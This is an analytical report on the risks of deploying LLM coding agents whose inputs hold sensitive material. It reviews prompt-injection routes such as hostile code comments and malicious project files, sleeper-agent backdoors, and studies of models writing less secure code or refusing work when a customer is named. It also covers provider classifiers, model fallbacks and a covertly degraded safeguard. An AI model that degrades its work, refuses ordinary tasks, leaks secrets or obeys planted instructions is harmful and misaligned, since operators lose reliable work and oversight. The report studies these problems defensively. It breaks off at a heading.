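# Deploying LLM Agents When Their Inputs May Contain Sensitive Material

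## How sensitive material reaches an agent and what it can change

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) is a program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives a task as text and outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a file reader, a web search or a command line. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer.

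A typical agent involves two organisations. The provider trains the model or serves it over an interface. The operator configures the agent and runs it, usually on its own files and for its own staff or customers. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, and people at the operator type only a small part of it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agentic system: the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is sound but insufficient, because an agent collects most of its input itself and can encounter sensitive material even during a harmless task.

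### One coding run, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex adds each tool result to the end of the previous prompt, so at every step the model works from everything so far, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* itemises an illustrative session of its own coding agent, Claude Code, in tokens (the word fragments that models process). The user's one typed request, to fix a login bug, takes up 45 tokens.

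By then, roughly 7,850 tokens have loaded. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, takes 4,200. A project file with conventions and build commands takes 1,800, and the agent's own notes from earlier sessions take 680. The rest describes the user's preferences, the available tools and skills, and the machine. None of it appears on the user's screen.

Sensitive material can be in the agent's context from the start. The operator may have named its organisation in the system prompt, and the notes may name last week's client. Claude Code also loads the latest commits, which are records of recent code changes and can mention a security hole that hasn't been fixed. Codex gives the model the path of the current folder, which in Bolin's example contains his user name. The project file carries a different risk because anyone who can get a change accepted into the repository, where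 the project's code is stored, can rewrite the file. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) study it as a route for attackers for that reason in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*.

The request comes next. The user knows this part best, but people paste long error logs into it without reading them, and some products insert a stored user profile before it.

In Anthropic's session, the model then reads four files totaling 6,900 tokens, and the user sees a one-line notice for each. Two rules files also load automatically because their patterns match the files the agent opened.

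An agent can pick up sensitive information from the files it opens, even if the user keeps that information out of the prompt. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on AI and semiconductors, gave Fox News the example of licence headers, the legal text at the top of many source files that identifies who owns the code. A developer at a government agency might be careful never to mention the agency to the model, but the agent can still find its name in the header of a file. Heim was commenting on *What's in America's Code?*, in which the US defence contractor Booz Allen reports that several Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt pointed to the US government. He found the study credible, but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice" and doubted that anyone had built it in on purpose.

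Files also contain text from strangers. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) lists online forums, third-party dependencies, shared repositories and the output of other models as sources of code in a developer's project. A comment in such code looks like any other, and the model reads it along with the rest of the code.

Anthropic's session contains no web search, but an agent stuck on an unfamiliar error may well run one. The search tool then adds text from outside pages directly to the agent's context. If the agent is fixing a login bug, those pages might include a working exploit, or instructions that someone wrote for any agent that reads the page.

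Tool results are the last large source. The test run in Anthropic's session returns 1,200 tokens, but the user sees only the pass count. Logs deserve particular care. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a scenario in which the software between the model and its tools records every call, including passwords, in a file on disk. When someone later asks the agent to read the recent logs and explain what happened, its reply contains the passwords.

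Finally, the model edits the code and writes a summary. The context now holds about 19,700 tokens, of which the user typed 45, and all of it stays for the next request. When a session grows too long, Claude Code summarizes the conversation and then, according to Anthropic, rereads up to five of the files it has used, choosing the most recently modified. So a licence header can drop out of the context and come back. Notes that the agent saves to memory last longer, and material from one task can turn up in another weeks later.

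### Sensitive context and its four effects

In this report, sensitive context means material that must not be disclosed, or that may change how an agent does a task when the task does not call for the change. A good deal of context should change the work. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark study of how surrounding code affects security, gives the example of a new web endpoint that needs a project-specific permission. An agent that misses the permission writes insecure code. The name in a licence header, however, should not affect a login function, because a competent programmer would write the same function whoever owned the file. People call a particular word, identity or topic a trigger when they suspect it of changing the agent's behaviour.

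Such material can do four things, and an operator has to handle them separately.

Sensitive material may cause degradation, a fall in the correctness, security or completion rate of the model's work. In the best-known case, reported in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code more often when its system prompt placed the customer in Tibet. Non-political details can also cause degradation. In an example from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a model checking code for security holes misses one when the stated author is a principal security engineer but finds it when the stated author is a junior developer.

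Sensitive material can also stop an agent's work. Providers train models to refuse some requests, and many also run classifiers, separate automated checks that can block a request or hand it to a less capable model (a fallback). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that these checks also review memory, connected services, search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Some blocks are false positives, in which the check flags something harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a reporter's question, "What is protein?", triggered a switch to a fallback model, though the same question got a normal answer within days.

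Disclosure is different because it can happen while the agent is doing its job well. One case in *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) starts with an access key that someone has committed to a repository by mistake. The agent needs the key to find the leak and issue a replacement. But it also copies the key into the security case, the results document and the handoff note to the engineers, none of whom need it. These copies may spread the key further than the original mistake would have.

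The fourth effect is prompt injection, in which somebody writes text into the agent's inputs to make it follow their instructions instead of the operator's. The agencies' example is a phishing email that causes an email-reading agent to download malware. For a coding agent, the instruction can be an ordinary code comment that recommends an insecure function.

| Effect | Usual cause | What the operator sees | Where to look for a remedy |
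|---|---|---|---|
| The model works worse | Associations from training, seldom proven | Output that looks normal | Comparison over many runs; fewer needless cues; another model |
| Refusal, block or model switch | Refusal training or the provider's classifiers | Usually a refusal, an error or a notice | Provider settings and access schemes; a planned fallback |
| Disclosure of confidential data | The agent holds a secret and has somewhere to put it | Often nothing, until someone searches the outgoing text | Keeping secrets out of reach; software rules on where data may go |
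| Hostile instructions | A person who planted the text | Odd tool calls, or nothing at all | Less authority for agents that read untrusted text |

Some real cases fit more than one row. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers to certain requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible. The cause was a provider's safeguard, but a user would have seen only a worse answer. A project file in which an attacker argues against safety checks in code also fits more than one row, because the cause is hostile text but the result, if the attack works, is ordinary-looking code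 with a vulnerability.

### Why worse work is the hardest to see

An operator can see a refusal message, search for a leaked key because it is a known string, and find an injected instruction in a file, though that may take a while. Degraded code leaves no comparable sign, because the same model also writes flawed code when no trigger is present. A single program, whether good or bad, therefore can't show whether there was a trigger.

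Chance variation makes this worse. Santos de Moura and colleagues had agents complete the same programming tasks with and without a malicious project file and compared the results in 204 pairs. In 30 pairs, about one in seven, only one of the two programs was secure. The secure program came from the run with the file in 15 of these pairs and from the run without it in the other 15. Someone who checked only a few of them could have concluded that the file harmed security or that it improved it. Ordinary tests would not have settled the question, since a program can pass all of them and still be open to attack.

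The effect of sensitive context can be shown by comparing an agent's average result with a baseline, its average on the same tasks without that context. For code, the usual measure is the vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs judged to contain an exploitable flaw. A scanner or reviewing model can mark safe code as flawed, so even the baseline is only as reliable as the method used to judge the code.

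CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote at baseline and in 27.2% of those it wrote with a trigger, a system prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Nearly three quarters of the programs written with the trigger were still free of serious flaws by CrowdStrike's measure, though the relative figure sounds far more alarming than the absolute one. CrowdStrike describes the effect as a long-term average, and someone who generated ten programs each way should expect about two flawed ones without the trigger and three with it, and would probably dismiss the difference.

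Booz Allen makes the same point about its own findings, and adds that most companies run each test prompt only once before they buy. Its headline result also shows why a percentage increase should be reported with its baseline. One Chinese model produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt named a US government agency, but the chart plots only the percentage changes. The increase could be from one flaw to 2.3, which an operator would accept in many settings, or from ten to 23, which would lead the operator to stop the deployment.

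The measured effect of a sensitive disclosure can also depend on the baseline. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks in three versions: with no user profile, with a bland profile about work and hobbies, and with the same profile plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8%, 38.1% and 46.0% of them, respectively. The profile with the disclosure raised refusals by 18.2 points over the bare task but by 7.9 points over the bland profile. Claims about the disclosure should use the 7.9-point figure, because more than half of the 18.2-point increase comes from having any profile at all. Even the smaller figure needs caution, because the added sentence had a modest effect across the models tested, and the effect did not always remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

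## Experiments on whether sensitive context makes generated code less secure

Three companies have reported that a Chinese model wrote less secure code when the prompt named a politically sensitive customer. Each sells something that becomes more attractive if the finding is true, and outsiders who tried to repeat the earliest experiment found no effect. The evidence justifies testing an agent before it works with sensitive material, but it is too weak to predict how large the effect will be in any given deployment.

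### CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, got its figures of 19% and 27.2% from 50 coding tasks in ten categories, including database access, web development and cryptography. It paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most went on to name a kind of organisation, a place or group, or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, so each model received 30,250 prompts.

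The researchers ran the published 671-billion-parameter model directly, because DeepSeek's app and online service might have added filters. They also ran two open models from Western companies and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed stronger effects than the full model.

An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) then scored each program from 1, exceptionally secure, to 5, critically vulnerable. To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 programs on the same scale, and the judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%. That is decent, but the 9% error rate is about as large as the 8.2-point effect. The errors do little harm if they are equally common with and without a trigger. However, the word "Tibet" in a code comment might itself change the judge's scores, which could matter a lot, and 85 programs are too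 few to rule that out.

CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, led to significantly less secure code. The numbers behind the best-known example are fairly small. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 programs, it represents 47 or 48 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike chose this example from 120 possible comparisons with the baseline, and examples chosen that way tend to overstate the true effect. It doesn't name its significance test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, the researchers had reason to suspect these topics in advance, which makes a chance result less likely.

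Another problem with the example is that its prompt adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the baseline. Code for industrial equipment might be less secure in the model's training data whatever the country. A fair comparison would use a prompt that mentions an industrial control system but no location, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for that.

CrowdStrike also describes individual programs. R1 wrote sound PHP code for processing PayPal payments when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet its output stated that the program followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, with several triggers in one prompt. The application had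 user accounts and an administration page but no working login check, so anyone could open that page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the programs stored passwords with weak protection or none. A football fan club's website also had flaws, which CrowdStrike describes as much milder, but CrowdStrike publishes no counts for the comparison.

R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always accepted them. The researchers had added no outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. Because of these refusals, any vulnerability rate for R1's Falun Gong code covers only the requests it fulfilled.

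### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025. In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* describes a design that borrows heavily from CrowdStrike's. The system prompt opens with the same sentence as CrowdStrike's, followed by either one of 26 descriptions of a customer or nothing. Of the eight tasks, four ask for a new program, three ask for a change to an existing one, and one asks for a security audit of an application with ten planted flaws. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

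The main comparison is between a prompt that names no customer and one that names a US federal agency. The table lists the results alongside each model's refusal rate on a separate group of tasks, such as building an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers. The refusal rates come from Booz Allen's chart, matched to the models as in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

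| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the prompt names a US agency | Refusal rate on tasks that Beijing would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

These changes are in a vulnerability score, whereas CrowdStrike measured the share of programs with flaws. Booz Allen combined several scoring methods and doesn't explain the unit. A model's score could more than double if it put more flaws into programs that were already insecure. Kimi K2.5 had the best overall score, ahead of the American model, so the findings don't support a simple ranking by country. Booz Allen nevertheless recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure.

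Booz Allen gives no error ranges or significance tests, and it doesn't state how many programs each of the five changes is based on, so DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise. Qwen's 130% is less likely to be noise, but it too could be based on very few programs. The example prompt beside the chart is for an internal administration console. If that was the only task in the comparison, each side had at most 15 programs per model, and one or two very bad ones could change the average a lot.

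Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix (the main report gives "more than 2,800") received a vulnerability score, so the total overstates the evidence. Five models, eight tasks and 27 system prompts make 1,080 combinations in English alone, which leaves an average of less than one scored run per combination. Because the key tests were repeated 15 times, many of the other combinations must have had no scored runs.

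Booz Allen attributes the missing 2,373 runs to refusals. That seems inconsistent with its chart, where the five models' average refusal rate is about 35%, even on prompts designed to provoke refusals. Booz Allen also states in the appendix that every Chinese vendor refused the China-related version of these prompts "in all cases", but the chart shows a refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek.

Dropping refused runs can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose a model refuses the simpler half of its tasks when the prompt names a US agency. The remaining programs will be longer and have more flaws on average, even if the model wrote each one as it would have for anyone else. If the model instead refuses the tasks on which it would have done worst, the scores will understate the harm. The only way to avoid this is to compare just the tasks that the model completed under both prompts, and Booz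 Allen publishes no such comparison.

Some of the tests replaced the single phrase with a longer description, or persona. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with no further background. The American persona works for a defence contractor, and its description adds that all code undergoes rigorous security review and must meet named security standards. Those instructions alone should lead a model that follows them to write safer code. This might explain Claude's improvement, and it would make an increase in flaws more surprising. It is unclear whether the instructions affect the headline figures, because the chart's title refers both to a persona and to the short phrase about a federal agency, which has no security language. Comparing the American persona with a Chinese one that has nearly matching security instructions would be much cleaner, but the appendix gives no scores for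 the pair.

It is also unclear how Booz Allen ran the Chinese models. A company representative told Fox News that the team had used them online, but the main report mentions both online and local copies. An online service can add its own instructions and filters, and Lennart Heim told Fox News that models accessed this way may be more prone to bias. An operator who runs a private copy of Qwen3-Coder might therefore see a different result.

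### The dispute over Booz Allen's findings

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the stronger claims were "not fully supported as presented". He objected mainly to the prompts. A real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that the FBI needs some code, and unnecessary political or institutional words may change the output in ways that have little to do with ordinary use. He also thought Booz Allen had published too little to establish a cause or to generalise to Chinese models as a class.

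Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is a best practice in security evaluations. This fairly answers Olejnik's complaint about artificial prompts, since an agent can encounter such names without anyone typing them. It does not address Olejnik's other complaint, which would have been resolved by more data.

CrowdStrike's earlier report of a similar result supports the Booz Allen study less than it seems to, though it was part of the reason Heim found the study more credible. Booz Allen reused CrowdStrike's PayPal task and its Tibetan financial institution and tested a later DeepSeek model, so it was well placed to check the earlier finding directly, but it published no score for that combination. Its headline result concerns a US agency, a kind of customer that CrowdStrike didn't single out as a cause of worse code.

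Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike ends its post with an advertisement for its security platform. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and does technology work for the US government, which would need more of these services if it adopted the recommended ban. These interests are no reason to assume that either firm misreported its results, but they make it more important to see the underlying data. To their credit, CrowdStrike stresses that the triggers do not produce insecure code every time, and Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment.

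### An attempt to repeat the DeepSeek result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh tried four ways of reproducing CrowdStrike's finding. They did the work within MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and note their lack of a security background as a limitation. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method, so Kroiz and Singh had to write their own tasks and judge instructions.

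Their closest replication of CrowdStrike's experiment used two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five runs of each. As in the original, a language model graded the programs from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. They again found no difference when they replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question suited to each task, such as whether the program was open to SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands through a form field).

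Next they set security aside and tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. It solved contest problems and realistic repository tasks normally, even when the prompt described a water-treatment supplier devoted to spreading Falun Gong ideology. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they ran two triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark built by Meta and CrowdStrike. A program that scans code for known flaws, rather than a language model, graded the output. This test showed no noticeable difference either.

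The four null results are some evidence against an effect, but two problems weaken them. The closest imitation had only 100 programs per condition, so a standard significance test would miss a real rise in the vulnerability rate from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. A commenter also noticed that R1's vulnerability rate without a trigger was oddly high in one experiment, at 85%. From there the rate can rise by at most 15 percentage points, and it doesn't change if a trigger adds a second flaw to an already flawed program.

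The commenter first suspected that the grader was raising false alarms, then read the programs and concluded that R1 was writing insecure code most of the time. Kroiz and Singh thought that the tasks might be too hard or the judge's instructions poor, but several variants of each did not help. The same model had a baseline vulnerability rate of 19% in one laboratory and 85% in another. The rate evidently depends on the tasks and the grader at least as much as on the model, so an operator can't rely on a baseline from another study. The replication counts against a large, easily reproduced effect, but it is not a refutation.

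### A test with working attacks

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the newest experiment, in which Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, judged generated code by attacking it rather than reading it. Hirundo ran its own copy of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder and had it repeatedly build the same web service, which lets users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer named in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then started each application and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, an open security benchmark, and counted it as hackable if any attack worked.

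The model built 190 applications for each named customer. Luria's headline finding is that applications for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The absolute rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, an article on a Japanese security news site. If those rates refer to all 190 applications, the 11-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points, which makes it about as uncertain as CrowdStrike's result for Tibet. An operator should be at least as worried about the 59% rate as about the gap.

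Comparing an American contractor with a Chinese one can't show whether the model did worse for one or better for the other, but a smaller test compared the US contractor with a neutral customer. It used 70 applications per prompt and added an instruction to write secure code. The US contractor's applications were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral customer's. If this holds up, asking for secure code would not fix the problem. Luria also reports that one flaw, which exposed all the stored secrets to anyone with an account, was 28% more common when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group.

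Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and the altered model built working applications for ten other tasks as often as the original did. This is the most direct evidence so far that political training is involved. The evidence would be stronger if Hirundo had also tested a model altered to the same degree for an unrelated purpose, because any change to the weights might affect a modest gap.

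The result concerns one type of application and one small model, although Luria presents it as proof. Hirundo also sells the treatment. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team. The test should be fairly easy to repeat, since the benchmark and both versions of the model are public.

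### Ordinary personal details

Few operators will mention Falun Gong in a system prompt, but many will include a job title, a nationality or a level of experience. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested such details on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They gave each model 1,055 programming puzzles, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of 18 descriptions of the developer. The descriptions combined a nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), a gender, and junior or senior status.

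With Gemini, the share of correct programs fell from 67.6% under the neutral prompt to an average of 66.0% when the prompt included a description of a developer. The share was below the baseline for all 18 descriptions, but only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a drop of 3.6 points for a junior, non-binary Indian developer.

GPT-OSS's share of correct programs instead rose, from 36.7% under the neutral prompt to an average of 41.2% under the 18 descriptions, and the rise was significant for every description. This may be because the model hit its output limit less often. It left 275 answers unfinished under the neutral prompt, compared with about 203 under the average description. The published percentages match shares of all 1,055 problems, so unfinished answers seem to have been counted as failures. Among finished answers, about 50% were correct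 under the neutral prompt and 51% under the descriptions.

Gupta and colleagues found no pattern in security flaws across personas. This is only partly reassuring, because the test tasks were algorithm puzzles, which seldom involve passwords, databases or web requests. Their scanner raised just 40 warnings, all minor, in about 20,000 programs written by Gemini. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a trigger that makes login code less secure.

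GPT-OSS mentioned one irrelevant detail, the developer's nationality, in 70% of its reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) but in only 17% of its answers. Gemini's programs also scored lower on a maintainability index, particularly those written for junior developers. Some of the difference may come from extra text in Portuguese or Spanish, which can affect the index without making the program worse.

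Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, with either no persona or a short biography of one of two software engineers or a research librarian. The biography described who the model was supposed to be, whereas Gupta and colleagues described the user. The librarian's biography contained no instruction about writing code. Each model did every task five times under each condition.

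Under the librarian persona, the average share of tests that Claude's programs passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. In 55 of its 60 replies, Claude said in some form that it was a librarian, not a programmer, and 12 replies contained no code. Those 12 account for about three quarters of Claude's drop. If Salomon and colleagues had left refusals out of the scoring, as Booz Allen did, most of the effect would have disappeared.

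They registered their main hypotheses in advance, but they noticed and counted the role-playing only afterwards, and they didn't measure security. Even so, the drop in correctness is too large to ignore, and it occurred in an American model with no political content in the prompt. An operator can avoid this problem by making sure that any identity given to a coding agent is one that writes code. The result also raises doubt about Booz Allen's longer personas, which likewise told the model who it was.

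### Possible causes

Heim considers deliberate sabotage "pretty implausible" and thinks the extra flaws are a side effect of training Chinese models to follow the party line. CrowdStrike suggests a similar explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply might learn to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then affect work unrelated to politics.

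CrowdStrike suggests that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas. The best-known demonstration ran in the opposite direction, with researchers training a model to write insecure code and finding that it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions. This makes the idea plausible, but it remains a guess about R1, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

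Hirundo's altered model supports the side-effect explanation, but Booz Allen's figures fit it less well. Kimi K2.5 refused 32% of the politically sensitive tasks, so it had evidently learned some political limits, yet its code was no worse when written for a US agency. MiniMax refused far more often than Qwen but showed a much smaller rise in flaws. Political training alone does not seem to be enough to degrade the code, although data from four models with no error ranges can't rule much out.

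A deliberate trigger is technically possible. Heim pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic trained models, known as sleeper agents, to behave normally until a condition such as a particular year appeared, and then to write insecure code. Nobody has shown that a Chinese company built such a model. Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof of intent, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Luria calls their findings "early evidence of backdoors", which is a stronger claim than either firm made.

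The size of the effect also fits poorly with sabotage. Most programs written with CrowdStrike's trigger had no serious flaws, and R1 wrote some flawed code without it too. A saboteur might want a weak effect because it would be harder to detect, but they would then have to find out which of their target's programs were flawed, and in what way.

A less political possibility is that almost any change of wording moves the result a little. *The Language of Security* (2026) split prompts for security-relevant code into their grammatical parts, removed one part at a time, and concluded that phrasing directly affects how secure the generated code is. If so, comparing a prompt that mentions Tibet with one that mentions nobody is a poor test, because any added phrase might have had some effect. A better test compares it with several prompts, each containing a different harmless phrase of similar length.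 Booz Allen included a football club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant for this purpose, but published no separate scores for them. Hirundo's neutral group included the football club.

If generated code really is less secure for customers whom Beijing dislikes, wording alone would not explain why. The evidence for that pattern currently comes mainly from CrowdStrike's and Hirundo's results. The side-effect explanation is probably the most likely of the three, but not by enough for an operator to rely on it. If it is right, a developer may not know which words affect its own model, and a model from any country could have triggers that nobody has looked for.

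### Newer models and agents

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested newer models than these experiments did, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for the evaluation company Vals AI. He measured political answers, not code security, but some of his tests varied the customer in much the same way, using a system prompt that placed the model inside a company in a given country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. So a stated customer still influences some newer models, at least on political subjects.

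In Ozerov's test, an American setting generally made Chinese models' answers less favourable to Beijing, as if the models were adapting to the customer. This counts slightly against the idea that they turn hostile towards Americans. A model could still adapt its answers this way and write worse code for the same customer, but ideally both would be measured in the same model.

He also found that refusals and pro-China answers typically became less common when Chinese models ran inside the software that turns them into coding agents. Single-prompt experiments might therefore overstate the problem for agents, although nobody seems to have checked whether code security follows the same pattern. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo also haven't tested the situation Heim warned about, in which the agent finds the customer's name in a licence header. All three put the name in the system prompt, where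 it is likely to influence the model more than it would at the top of one file among many.

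## Refusals and model switches caused by what the agent reads

If naming a customer does make a model write worse code, the cause is in its training. Providers can also change an agent's work from outside the model, with classifiers that block a request or send it to a less capable model. The evidence for these interventions is much better than for any political trigger, because providers themselves describe the classifiers and normally announce each switch.

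### How one document can change the model

An agent running on one of Anthropic's Fable models might be fixing a login bug when its web search returns a page that contains a working exploit. Anthropic's classifiers check the whole context with every request, so the exploit can cause a block even though the user asked only for a bug fix.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the cybersecurity check at launch screened all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations. When the probe flagged a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model decided whether to block it, taking the probe's verdict into account. Anthropic gave extra weight in training to long agentic tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

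In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the blocked request then runs again on an Opus model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the material that caused the block is often still in the context. According to Anthropic, the model that takes over depends on the subject:

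| What the classifier looks for | Model that answers after a block |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as exploits and malware | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI models | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None |

The last category can surprise operators. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common causes, including a scratchpad section that the model must fill in before it answers and a field called "reasoning" in a tool's input. The operator has to change the wording, since Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for these requests.

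Operators who build their own agents usually call the model through the API, where automatic model switching is off by default. A blocked request comes back as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category. If the block came before any output, the response has no content. An agent could mistake that empty reply for the end of the task and report success, so its code needs to check the stop reason.

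The operator can instead ask for a fallback in each request, either to the model Anthropic recommends or to a list of up to three models. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without trying Fable. So one web page can change the model for dozens of later steps, including steps unrelated to the exploit. The setting doesn't carry over to subagents, the further model calls that an agent's tools make, so those calls need their own fallback.

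Only a classifier's block triggers the switch. If the model declines in its written reply, as DeepSeek-R1 did with many requests to write code for Falun Gong, the operator can detect the refusal only from the text of that reply.

Choosing another recent Claude model doesn't avoid the checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities as subjects that may cause a request to be switched from Opus 5 or 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 still scan source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to allow that too. An agent that reviews its operator's own code should therefore be blocked less often than one that reverse-engineers malware.

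### What OpenAI does with suspected cyber traffic

OpenAI began with a similar arrangement. Its older *Cyber Safety* page on the coding agent Codex describes monitors that sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. API logs showed which model had answered, but only a test version of the command-line program then notified users of the switch.

Under the current API rules, set out in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can instead suspend access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious traffic passes a certain threshold. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the operator sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI can also block individual requests from organisations whose data it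 has agreed not to retain. In August 2026, it still listed a switch to a fallback model among the things a user might see.

Operators should worry about how widely a block applies. On Anthropic's API, a flagged document affects one request, or one conversation if a fallback follows. On OpenAI's, a single agent that analyses malware could cause every other agent in the organisation to lose access to its model, for what appears to be seven days unless support restores access sooner. Sending user identifiers is an easy precaution.

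### What Anthropic hid in June 2026

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic openly switched models for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It hid how it treated requests about building frontier AI models.

Anthropic secretly weakened Fable's own answers rather than switching models, though accounts of the episode differ on this. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, states that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". The methods Anthropic named were changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and making small adjustments to its weights.

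The affected 0.03% of traffic came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affected roughly 30% of it or more. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share lower. Anthropic had disclosed the practice publicly in its 319-page system card.

When Anthropic reversed the decision, it announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason (statement reproduced by Willison, 2026, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weak points, so a visible one has to be robust and takes longer to build. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so make fewer mistakes. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might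 see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new version.

Operators are better off with visible blocks than with weakened answers, even with the extra false positives. A program can count the blocks and work around them, but no operator setting could have revealed a weakened answer.

### How often the checks affect ordinary work

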